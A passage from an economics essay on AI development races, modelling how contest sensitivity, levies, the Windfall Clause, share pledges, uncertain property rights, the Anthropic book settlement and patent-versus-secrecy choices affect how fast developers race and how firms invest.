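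Gan calculates the chance of winning with a logit formula, which depends only on how far apart the developers finish:

*p*ₙ = e^(−*κ* × *T*ₙ) / [sum of e^(−*κ* × *T*) over all developers]

Here *κ* is the contest sensitivity, which measures how strongly an earlier finish raises a developer's chance of winning. At zero the winner is random, and at very high values the first to finish almost always wins. Gan's baseline value is 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. In a race of three, each developer has a one-in-three chance if all are level, while a developer that leads both rivals by a year has a 55 percent chance.

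Now consider whether a developer should take one more month. Gan calls the danger that an extra month removes the value of a month, *V*. A developer's delay protects all *N* developers, but it counts only its own share, *V*/*N*. The part of the danger from its speed that falls on others is the hazard externality. Against this benefit, the developer loses *r* because its income comes later, and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because its chance of winning falls. The developer stops slowing down when the benefit and the losses are equal. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

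*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *π* = *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*)

The symbol *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. The right-hand side is the hurdle, or how much danger a month of delay must remove before a racing developer will accept the delay. In Gan's baseline, a month of delay removes more danger when developers are moving faster, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

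With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is only the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month, because nobody gets ahead by hurrying and the rule accounts for the danger to all developers.

| Case | Computing used for research (%) | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
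|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers (baseline) | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Prize does not depend on speed (*κ* = 0) | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Contest sensitivity halved | 8 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Contest sensitivity doubled | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Two racing developers | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Four or five racing developers | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

Halving the contest sensitivity adds more than 11 months, while doubling it saves only about three months. With the sensitivity doubled, developers have already moved all the computing they can from customers to research, so they cannot go much faster.

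The hurdle is 5.0 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. These figures assume that each new developer brings its own computing capacity and that the total danger, at a given research share, is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, the contest part of the hurdle is highest with three developers, and additional developers can make each one slow down. The total danger still rises with the number of developers in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five. With only one developer, which like Kitch's prospector has no rival to race, the formula reduces to *V* = *r*, the same as under a common rule.

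### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 75 percent probability of catastrophe and the number of companies. He also assumed that racing developers use half of their computing for research, and fitted *κ* so that they would choose to do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such behaviour, but not whether a contest is what drives OpenAI or Anthropic.

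The 69-month figure depends on whose interests the common rule is meant to serve. Gan's rule maximizes the developers' joint earnings, so it leaves out customers' losses from waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Including customers' losses would probably shorten the race, and including the harm to everyone else would lengthen it. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best achievable result would be a 30-month race with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

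The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on the method. In the baseline, the contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability, but removing it after developers take full account of the danger they create closes only 39 percent. The average across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

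The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if second, an average of 44 percent. Below a probability of about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough in the model, without a contest, to explain why developers use half of their computing for research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than average. Still, someone who accepts such numbers has little reason to expect a smaller prize to slow developers much.

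*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) also suggests that the effect of the prize depends on its size relative to firms' other income. In its model, firms collect some income in every round of the race as well as a final prize, and they imitate whichever strategy has earned more. When the prize, averaged over the rounds, is much larger than the regular income, careless development can spread even though everyone would be better off with careful development. If carelessness makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Disaster in this model hurts only the careless firm, so the result does not depend on Gan's assumption that all developers share the danger.

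### Where ownership rules enter

Gan does not model copyrights, patents or contracts. Connecting them to *Π*, *B* and *κ* is an inference, but it helps explain why "stronger rights" can have opposite effects.

*B* includes the rights each developer keeps regardless of the outcome, such as trade secrets, long-term customer contracts and royalties already negotiated. If such rights doubled *B* in Gan's baseline, where the prize is three times *B*, the prize's share of industry value would fall from one half to one third and the hurdle from 8.3 to 5.75 percent. Developers would be richer but would race more slowly.

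Rights that only the winner can obtain are part of the prize, *Π*. The leading developer might use its model to fill a field with patents, or to enter its customers' markets and keep the profits. If the prize tripled while *B* stayed the same, its share would rise to three quarters. Gan reports that developers would then put 95 percent of their computing into research, the most they can.

The contest sensitivity, *κ*, depends on how the law treats the firm that comes second. Only one applicant can patent a molecule, which makes *κ* high. A rule that let an independent second inventor also use the molecule would lower *κ*. Distillation probably lowers it too, since a rival that can quickly train on the leader's answers loses less by being a few months behind.

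One rule can change several of these quantities. Denying copyright to AI output makes that output less valuable to every developer, whether it wins or loses the race. If this reduces *Π* and *B* by the same percentage, the speed of the race doesn't change. Contracts that let customers switch developers easily lower *Π* by weakening the winner's hold on the market, but they also make every developer's existing business less secure. Lawmakers who want to slow a race would need to know which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

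### Two levies

Suppose a government takes 50 percent of everything developers earn from the race. Both *Π* and *B* fall by half, so

*π* = 0.5*Π* / (0.5*Π* + *N* × 0.5*B*) = *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*)

The levy makes the developers poorer, but it cancels out of the hurdle calculation, so the hurdle is still 8.3 percent and the race still takes 18 months. The result is the same for a levy of 10 percent or 90 percent.

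Now suppose the government takes 50 percent of the contest prize alone. With the prize down from three times *B* to one and a half times, its share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the hurdle becomes

0.75 + 7.5 × 2/3 = 5.75 percent a month

Gan does not report this exact case, but it falls between two that he does. At a hurdle of 5.0 percent, the research share is 11 percent and the race lasts 27.7 months. At about 6.8 percent, the share is 25 percent and the race lasts 22.1 months. The levy would therefore extend the race from 18 months to between 22 and 28.

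Sharing part of the prize among the developers would slow them further. If all three shared half of the prize equally, the winner would give up a third of the prize and each loser would gain a sixth. The prize's share of industry value would fall to 1/4 and the hurdle to 4.5 percent, the same as when the contest sensitivity is halved, so the race would take about 29 months. The developers would lose nothing on average, because the money stays in the industry. But competition authorities would have good reason to worry about rivals pooling their profits.

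| Policy | Prize's share of industry value (*π*) | Hurdle (% a month) | Length of the race (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 8.3 | 18 |
| 50% levy on all returns | 1/2 | 8.3 | 18 |
| 50% levy on the prize | 1/3 | 5.75 | 22 to 28 |
| Half of the prize pooled and shared equally | 1/4 | 4.5 | 29 |

In Loury's model, halving the reward doubled the wait, which seems to contradict the second row, but the two models differ in what firms give up for speed. Loury's firms spend money on research, and a levy reduces their winnings without reducing that cost. Gan's developers already have their computing capacity, which doubles every six months whatever they do, and they choose only how to use it. The only downside of research for them is the danger, and a levy reduces what they could lose in a catastrophe as much as what they could win.

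Real developers decide both how many chips to buy and what share of them to use for research. A general levy would give them less reason to buy chips but no reason to reduce the share used for research. The race would still slow down because developers would have less computing power. The size of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power suggests that this effect could be large.

If a firm in Loury's race can deduct its research spending, a 50 percent levy halves both the cost of a team and the reward, so hiring the second team is still worthwhile. But firms that lose the race benefit from the deduction only if they have other profits or the government refunds its value. A start-up with neither would bear the full cost of failure and receive half of the gain from success, so the levy could drive out new entrants while large companies continue at the same speed.

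Taxing only the prize is difficult because no company's accounts separate the profit it earned by winning from the profit it would have earned anyway. A government could instead tax unusually high profits. That would work if the winner earns far more than everyone else, but it would also tax a developer that does well for reasons unrelated to the race.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a voluntary version of such a tax, in which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large future profits. Each year, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world economic output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent of output, and 50 percent on anything above that. In one of the paper's examples, a company that makes $5 trillion in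 profit in a world economy of $268 trillion owes about $488 billion, or a tenth of that profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to help workers who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and encourage responsible development. They did not aim to slow a race. They even required that signatories always gain from earning more and stay competitive with companies that don't sign.

Because the rates rise with profits, the clause takes a larger percentage from a winner than from a loser, which should slow a race somewhat. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion, that each of Gan's three developers earns $1 trillion a year whoever wins, and that the winner earns another $3 trillion. A loser owes $9 billion and the winner owes $609 billion, so the clause takes a fifth of the extra $3 trillion but less than 1 percent of the first $1 trillion. If the developers value their future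 income in proportion to these profits, the hurdle falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent, which adds at most about four months to the race. If profits are a tenth as large, the winner owes only $3 billion out of $400 billion, and the race hardly changes.

Bova and colleagues added a simpler clause to Armstrong's model and found a much stronger effect. The winner donates a fraction *τ* of the whole prize, and *w* measures how bad the developers consider this use of the money. At *w* = 0 the donation is as good to them as winning, and at *w* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

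(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τw*)

Suppose the winner must donate half of the prize and *w* is 0.2. Enmity falls to 56 percent of what it was, and a winner with a lead of 0.3 is 54 percent safe instead of 30 percent. The losers get something they value when a rival wins, as they did when the developers pooled half of the prize.

If the developers don't value the donations at all, *w* is 1 and the two brackets are equal. The clause then acts as a levy on all returns, which cancels out, so it has no effect on safety. The choice of recipient can therefore matter as much as the amount. For example, donations to a medical research fund that every developer's staff admires might slow a race.

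Such a clause also works only if every competitor signs and the winner pays. Bova and colleagues suggest that it take effect only once every developer has joined, so that none is bound alone. They found that developers often gain by joining, especially when the race is most dangerous, because each would rather lose a safe race than risk a disaster. Payment is harder to guarantee because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company with a large enough share of the world economy might be able to ignore a court.

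### Share pledges and public stakes

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently offered shares instead of future donations. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that, as the companies prepared to sell stock to the public, they called sharing their wealth imperative because AI could disrupt people's work. Both plans are therefore mainly about redistribution, but they could still affect the race.

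Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October that the company would put 5 percent of its shares into a new fund, if its stockholders approve. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public benefit, and that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

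The first 5 percent is a claim on the whole company, including the business it keeps whether or not it wins the prize. It therefore cancels out of the hurdle, like any proportional levy. It could still slightly reduce investment, as a smaller reward does in Loury's model, but in the example with two firms and a $1 billion prize, each firm would still hire two teams.

The later additions behave more like a tax on the prize, because they are larger if Anthropic wins. Suppose the baseline is the value of a losing developer and a winner is worth four times as much, as in Gan's calculation. The winner's fund would hold 17 percent of its shares if each step is half the baseline value, or 11 percent if each step is 50 percent above the previous one. If all three developers made the same pledge, the hurdle would fall from 8.3 percent to between 7.6 and 7.9 percent, and the race would take at most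 four months longer.

Anthropic is the only developer to have made this pledge, and its board can choose to add no shares. One developer has limited influence on the pace in any case. Gan calculates that if one of three developers cut its research to 0.06 percent, the level under the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring.

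The fund could even make winning more attractive to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic owns the fund entirely, so its own managers may have a say in how the money is spent. If employees believe that Anthropic would spend the money better than a rival would, they have another reason to want Anthropic to win. In Bova's model, the losers have to value the donation as much as the winner does, and they may not if one competitor controls the fund.

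In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the offer at 1 to 5 percent and described it as the start of a public wealth fund that would share returns from AI with citizens. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) said the talks were at an early stage. Altman also discussed public ownership of AI companies with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Fortune (2026).

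A fixed 5 percent stake is another proportional claim, so it would move money to the public without slowing the race, even if every developer gave the same share. It might change the government's incentives more than the developers'. A state that owns part of one company profits when that company beats its rivals, so it may hesitate to impose a delay on it. If the state instead holds equal stakes in all of them, it has no financial interest in which one wins and loses nothing on the contest prize if they all slow down together. As an investor it would then favour something close to Gan's common rule, but it would have to impose that rule through its powers as a regulator, because 5 percent of the votes would not be enough.

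## Whether unclear rights delay investment or hasten it

In the race models, developers know what the winner will get, but real firms often have to invest before any court has decided what they can own. This uncertainty could make them either wait or hurry.

A firm that doesn't know whether it has an exclusive right may gain a lot by waiting to find out before investing. Waiting gains it nothing if it already knows it will have no such right, because there is nothing left to find out.

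### What a firm gains by waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a firm cannot recover its money after investing, being able to wait is valuable, because the firm may learn something that changes its decision.

Suppose the biotech firm is considering a trial that costs $100 million. The drug will be worth $180 million if the courts uphold the firm's patent and $60 million if they don't. The odds are even, the ruling will come in a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the firm starts now, its expected profit in millions of dollars is

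½ × 180 + ½ × 60 − 100 = 20

If it waits, it runs the trial only after a favourable ruling:

½ × (180 − 100) / 1.1 = 36.4

Waiting postpones the profit by a year but avoids an even chance of losing $40 million.

The firm delays because it is uncertain what the drug will be worth, not because the right is weak. If it knew the drug would be worth $120 million, the same as the average under uncertainty, it would start now, because waiting would only reduce its profit from $20 million to $18.2 million. If it knew the drug would be worth $60 million, it would never run the trial.

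Uncertainty about rights also doesn't delay a project that would be profitable with or without them. A drug worth $130 million with the patent and $110 million without it would justify the trial whatever the courts decided. Developers may be in that position with copyright in their models' output, because customers who need their computing capacity pay them for access.

A rival makes waiting riskier. If the firm loses the opportunity during the year with probability *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 36.4. When *q* is above 45 percent, the firm does better to start now.

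Court cases can also last much longer than a year. Thaler applied to register his picture in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026. If the biotech firm had to wait seven years for its ruling, waiting would be worth $20.5 million, and with even a 3 percent chance of losing the opportunity, the firm would do better to start at once. Some cases, like Thaler's, end without answering the question that most businesses care about.

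A firm that cannot wait may still invest less. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, treat the risk of losing the results as a cut in the return on every dollar. With a 30 percent risk, a firm needs a potential return 1.43 times as high as under a secure right to justify spending an extra dollar on research. Evidence for this effect is limited even for land, which economists have studied for much longer than AI. Lueck and Miceli cite a 1998 survey that found little statistical evidence that secure titles raise investment in developing countries. Investment can also affect what rights people have, so it is hard to tell which caused the other.

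### Hurrying to stake a claim

Unclear rights can hasten investment when a firm that takes control of something now is more likely to own it later. Under the rule of first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes control of it.

The United States gave away much of the West on this principle. *Original Assignment of Private Property* (Bouckaert, 1999) describes the Homestead Act of 1862, under which a family could claim 160 acres for about $10 and received title after living there for five continuous years. Settlers gained about 250 million acres this way. A family that waited until a plot could support a farm might find somebody else on it, so families had reason to move early and spend years on land that did not yet pay. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) criticized homesteading for causing wasteful races.

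In the worst case, competition uses up the land's entire value, as in Barzel's example of rival inventors. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, examined how people can avoid this. Whether they can depends largely on how different the claimants are.

Suppose the yearly income from a plot grows by 5 percent a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, which makes the plot worth 20 times its current income. Most settlers have to spend $1,000 to establish a claim. They will move in when the income reaches $50, because the plot is then worth what it costs them. A settler with lower costs therefore has to claim it just before then. The table compares this settler's gain with what they would gain if they had no rivals and could choose the best moment. Both amounts are valued at the date when the income reaches $50.

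| Cost to the cheapest settler | Gain with rivals | Gain without rivals | Share lost to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $250 | 100% |
| $800 | $200 | $313 | 36% |
| $500 | $500 | $500 | 0% |

A settler whose costs are half of everyone else's would have claimed the plot at the same time without rivals, so the race wastes nothing. The race uses up the plot's whole value only if the leading rivals have the same costs. Lueck and Miceli add that rivals can sometimes spend money to match the lowest-cost claimant's costs, which makes the race wasteful again.

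Some of the best evidence comes from Oklahoma, where settlers raced for plots. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) examines more than 73,000 claims from five land rushes and a lottery. Settlers went faster when the land was better or racing was cheaper, which suggests that racing used up part of the land's value. Bohanon and Coelho (1998) concluded that participants lost some, if not all, of their gains from the free land.

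Rushes are not always wasteful, however. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a study of water rights in the American West, finds no reason why a rush would have destroyed value there. At first, nobody knew the best places to divert water, and each claim gave later claimants new information. *Why the Rush?*, a later book by Allen and Leonard, argues that haste itself served a purpose in homesteading, because quickly moving millions of people into particular areas helped the United States establish control there without using its army. The government could therefore benefit from a race that was costly for the settlers.

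### Resources that AI has made valuable

The western land was unowned only under American law. Bouckaert points out that Native American tribes had their own systems of rights. AI companies also often want resources that other people already have some claim to.

Economists usually call an innovation disruptive when it threatens established companies. Beraja and Yuchtman argue that AI also disrupts property rights. Besides training data, their examples include low-altitude airspace for delivery drones, pavement space for robots and deep-sea organisms that might yield new drugs. They expect people to fight over the profits in court and then in politics. They also find it ironic that the output of language models has become a contested input, since competitors use it to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

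The comparison with homesteading fits airspace better than training data. A company may want to occupy a drone route early because two drones cannot fly through the same space at the same moment. Training on an article leaves it available to other developers, but an early developer still benefits because it can copy the article before the owner blocks access or demands payment, and because lawmakers may later spare those who have already copied it.

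In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, Nash (2009) describes the race that begins when people expect this kind of exemption, known as grandfathering. For example, governments have often based fishing quotas on past catches, so a fisher who expects quotas has a reason to catch more now.

### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows what can happen when a developer trains its models before the law is clear. The two sides signed the outline of the deal in August 2025, and a federal judge gave it final approval on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

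The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual legal minimum for infringement. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time qualified. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, which AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists as two of $300 million and two of $450 million, with the last due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports three appeals from August 2026. Law firms filed two over fees, and a class member filed the third, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things.

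The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of these books, but Anthropic did not gain ownership or a licence for future use. The authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. Unlike homesteaders, then, Anthropic did not gain title through early possession, but it could pay to settle the resulting claims afterwards.

The settlement is small beside what Anthropic now invests. It equals about 1 percent of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz reports the company has raised, or eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic was much smaller when it copied the books, and it could not have known what it would have to pay. The official notice to authors gave a possible range of $200 to $150,000 a work, or $96 million to $72 billion for all the works in the settlement.

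The top of this range may have deterred Anthropic less than it seems. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so if a start-up is worth $2 billion, damages of $5 billion hurt them as much as damages of $72 billion. Authors would bear the loss from any damages the company couldn't pay. A young company therefore has less reason to wait for a ruling than an established one with large assets.

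The $1.5 billion is also a poor measure of what unclear law costs a developer. Anthropic paid it for piracy, on which the court thought the authors had a strong case. The company could have bought the books instead, since an earlier ruling in the case allowed training on legally purchased copies (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). At an assumed $30 a copy, the works in the settlement would have cost about $14 million, roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic paid, plus the time and expense of scanning them.

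The case did not settle the law for anyone else, and a developer that had decided to wait for a final answer would still be waiting. The settlement set no precedent for the industry, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors in October 2026 that the application of copyright law to training "has not been authoritatively resolved".

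### Evidence on output ownership and AI investment

Developers kept investing during the training disputes despite unclear rights over their inputs, but the disputes don't show whether clear rules would have led them to invest more or less. Investors pay attention to the risk. City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts saw "significantly less legal uncertainty" over copyright claims for Anthropic than for OpenAI, a difference that could affect when a company goes public.

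There is less evidence on rights over output. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) argues that companies may be less willing to use AI-generated work if it has no copyright. The paper separates the cost of creating something from the cost of developing it into a product. AI can reduce the cost of creation so much that creators need less protection. In 2024 it had done far less to reduce the cost of filming a script or testing a drug, and companies are unlikely to pay for either if competitors can copy the result.

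This is an argument rather than a measurement, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues support part of it with the history of recorded music. File sharing cut the industry's revenue significantly after 2000, but the cost of bringing an album to market also fell, from about a million dollars to very little, because musicians could record on cheap software and distribute songs online. The number of new songs rose sharply. So weaker protection need not reduce creative work if costs fall enough.

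Google kept increasing the share of its new code that AI writes even after the US Copyright Office took its position on prompts. But Google can protect its software in other ways, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how companies that depend on copyright would act.

None of this work isolates the effect of output ownership on AI investment, which would be difficult to measure. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case left the existing rule in place, so a change in share prices that day would reveal little. Comparing countries has the same weakness as the patent studies that Budish and colleagues reviewed, because AI developers also sell worldwide. Researchers could instead look for an unexpected ruling, possibly the decision in Allen's case, and compare products that depend on copyright in AI output with similar products that don't.

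### Who is likely to wait and who is likely to hurry

A firm can also hurry to make a claim and then wait to invest. Suppose the biotech firm would certainly lose its drug to a rival if it took no action before the ruling. It would then start the trial now and expect a profit of $20 million. But if it could protect its claim by spending $5 million on an early patent application, it would file now and decide about the trial later, raising its expected profit to $31.4 million. Unclear rights would lead the firm to file earlier and delay the trial.

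Competition for the claim could use up this gain. If four equally placed firms each had a one-in-four chance of winning it, each would be willing to spend up to $9.1 million. Together they would spend the full $36.4 million the claim is worth, just as equally matched settlers use up the value of their land.

A firm is most likely to delay when it cannot recover its costs, an unfavourable ruling would turn a profit into a loss, a ruling will come soon, and few rivals could take the opportunity in the meantime. Users with expensive projects fit this description best. A drug company will hesitate to fund a large trial if a court might later find that no human conceived the molecule. A film studio with an AI-written script risks less, because it would still own what its human crew created. The seller of dental software would gain little by waiting for a ruling, because the program costs so little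 to make.

Deployers have less reason to wait than the drug company. Most rent the model and much else they need, so they can stop without losing much, and their rivals can start just as easily. Deployers are likely to launch products quickly but avoid long-term spending on AI-generated material that competitors could copy.

Unclear rights are most likely to hasten investment when rivals are close behind, the project would be profitable under either ruling, or early possession strengthens a later claim. Developers are often in all three situations. They earn access fees no matter who owns the output, and they have reason to collect data before its owners restrict access. A clear rule on who owns AI output would therefore probably change users' spending on trials and films more than how fast developers build models.

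## How ownership rules affect secrecy

A firm that cannot own a discovery may still profit from it by keeping it secret. Patent law gives inventors a reason to disclose their work. The inventor publishes a description that would let a skilled reader repeat the invention, and in return gets an exclusive right that usually lasts 20 years from filing. Rivals can then see what to avoid, ask for a licence or build on the idea, although they may also find a way around the patent. A trade secret requires no disclosure and can last indefinitely, unless a rival works it out.

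Png's *Secrecy and Patents* (2017) models how a firm chooses between the two. For a product that depends on a single technology, and leaving aside any head start, the firm should take out a patent when

(*R* − *A*) × *M* > *c*

where *R* is the chance that a competitor works out the secret, *A* the chance that it invents a way around the patent, *M* the profit from being the only producer and *c* the extra cost of patenting.

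Suppose *M* is $100 million and *c* is $1 million, and a competitor has a 90 percent chance of copying an unpatented drug by analysing it but only a 30 percent chance of getting around a patent. The patent gives the firm an expected profit of $69 million, compared with $10 million from secrecy. A method for training AI models is harder to copy because it never leaves the developer's servers. If rivals have a 20 percent chance of working it out and a 70 percent chance of getting around a patent on it, the expected profit is $80 million from secrecy and $29 million from the patent. The patent would also be hard to enforce, since rivals would use the method on their own machines, where the developer can't see it.

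If no human conceived the drug, the firm cannot get a valid patent on it. The firm would then expect to earn only $10 million, so it would abandon the drug rather than spend $30 million on the remaining trials. The developer would lose nothing under the same rule, because it would have kept its training method secret anyway.

### Inventing without patents

The nineteenth century offers a good test of what inventors do when they cannot get patents. Some European countries had no patent law, and most inventors could not afford to patent abroad, so the law at home mattered more than it does now. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, classified 32,952 exhibits from the world's fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues include unpatented inventions, and national committees chose the exhibits competitively.

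Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of innovation. Switzerland, which had no patent laws, sent the second-highest number of exhibits per person to the 1851 world's fair. But inventors in countries without patents invented different kinds of things. Scientific instruments made up a quarter of these countries' exhibits, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere, and these countries showed much less machinery. Secrecy protected instruments well, and exhibitors had patented only about 10 percent of them, compared with nearly 40 percent of manufacturing machines. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing, another industry that relied on secrecy, rose from 11 to 37 percent of Dutch exhibits.

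Only three small countries in the study lacked patents, and they could copy foreign inventions freely, which may have helped them. A fair also misses processes that their owners kept secret. The pattern across industries is more convincing than the finding about the total, partly because it also appears in other data. In a later study of more than 8,000 British and American exhibits, Moser (2012) found that inventors used patents most where competitors could easily take a product apart. Even in Britain, which had a patent law, 89 percent of the 1851 exhibits were unpatented.

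When inventors choose secrecy, the public loses the knowledge that a patent would have published. Chemical firms began to patent more in the late nineteenth century, when advances in chemistry made their products easier to analyse. Moser (2010), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American chemical innovation then became less geographically concentrated, which suggests that published patents helped knowledge spread. World's fair exhibits also increased in German states that adopted Prussia's patent law, which Donges and Selgert (2022) attribute to more competition and freer diffusion of knowledge.

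Png's more recent evidence comes from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which American states passed at different times from about 1980. The act generally strengthened protection, for example by making it unlawful merely to acquire a secret improperly. Png measured each company's exposure to the act by where it did its research, and used the timing of three unrelated uniform laws to separate the act's effect from other changes in the states. After one year, the act was associated with 38.6 percent fewer patents. The effect was smaller in later years, as the model would predict if firms quickly moved inventions into secrecy and then gradually launched more products, some with new patents.

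Secrecy can also support investment. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) associates the act with 3.2 percent more research spending by the average drug company and 3.1 percent more by the average computer maker, but with no significant change among makers of soap or industrial machinery. But some state courts go further and let an employer stop an inventor from joining a rival if the inventor would "inevitably disclose" the employer's secrets. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay found that this doctrine reduced innovation. However, they measured innovation by inventors' patents, and Png's results suggest that firms may have kept some inventions secret instead of patenting them.

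This evidence suggests that refusing patents on inventions that AI makes autonomously would change what firms develop more than how much they invent. Firms would put more money into results they can keep secret and less into molecules that anyone can analyse.

### What developers and users keep secret

Developers hide their training methods and, often, what their unreleased models can do. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) points out that access to an idea depends both on whether the inventor discloses it and on how visible it is in the product. A model's answers reveal much about its abilities but little about how the developer trained it. Hiding an unreleased capability also keeps rivals from learning that it is possible. If a developer learns that a rival's model can do a difficult task, it knows where to spend its own research money.

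Users have different secrets to protect. The biotech firm can keep its agent's failed designs as a trade secret, but a rival may get the same designs from the same model. Laboratory results are safer because a rival would have to repeat the experiments. Keeping those results secret also causes the most waste. If five firms each spend $2 million testing the same useless molecule, four of them have spent a total of $8 million to learn what the first already knew.

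### Hiding that an AI did the work

A user may be willing to publish a book or a molecule but reluctant to admit that an AI made it. In the United States, a user who admits this can lose a copyright or patent.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and describe what the human author contributed. It also requires anyone who had already registered a work without doing this to correct the record. The Office may cancel a registration if it discovers essential information is missing. A court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known.

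The second condition makes the court's penalty weaker than it sounds. An applicant who hides that a novel was written entirely by AI gets a certificate, which works until somebody proves how the novel was written. The applicant then loses a right they should never have had but, apart from a possible fine for lying, is no worse off than if they had told the truth and been refused. Someone who wrote part of a book has less to gain from hiding the AI's part, because the Office would have registered the human part anyway. Authors who use AI only as an aid have no legal reason to hide it, since *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) confirms that such use does not affect protection.

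There is little evidence of how many people take advantage of this. The Copyright Office noted in 2023 that some applicants had not disclosed AI material but had named AI tools in the title or acknowledgments. That looks more like confusion than concealment, because someone trying to hide an AI's work would be unlikely to name the tool. The low number of disclosures is a stronger sign of concealment. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, and almost three years after the guidance it had registered only thousands of works containing AI material. Even 10,000 would be less than 1 percent of the applications in that period. Some applicants are probably not disclosing AI material, but the figure cannot show how many, because many works contain none or too little to report.

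The motive to hide AI's role is stronger for patents, because a firm that admits no human conceived its molecule loses the whole patent on it. Hiding it would also leave less evidence, since patent examiners have little reason to ask where the idea came from.

A rival can ask in court who conceived a molecule, and the agent's logs would then be the best evidence. An American firm should keep those logs if its scientists shaped the molecule, but it has a reason not to keep them if the agent did everything. Without the logs, it would be harder to learn later how the agent reached its result.

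### Why developers publish proofs

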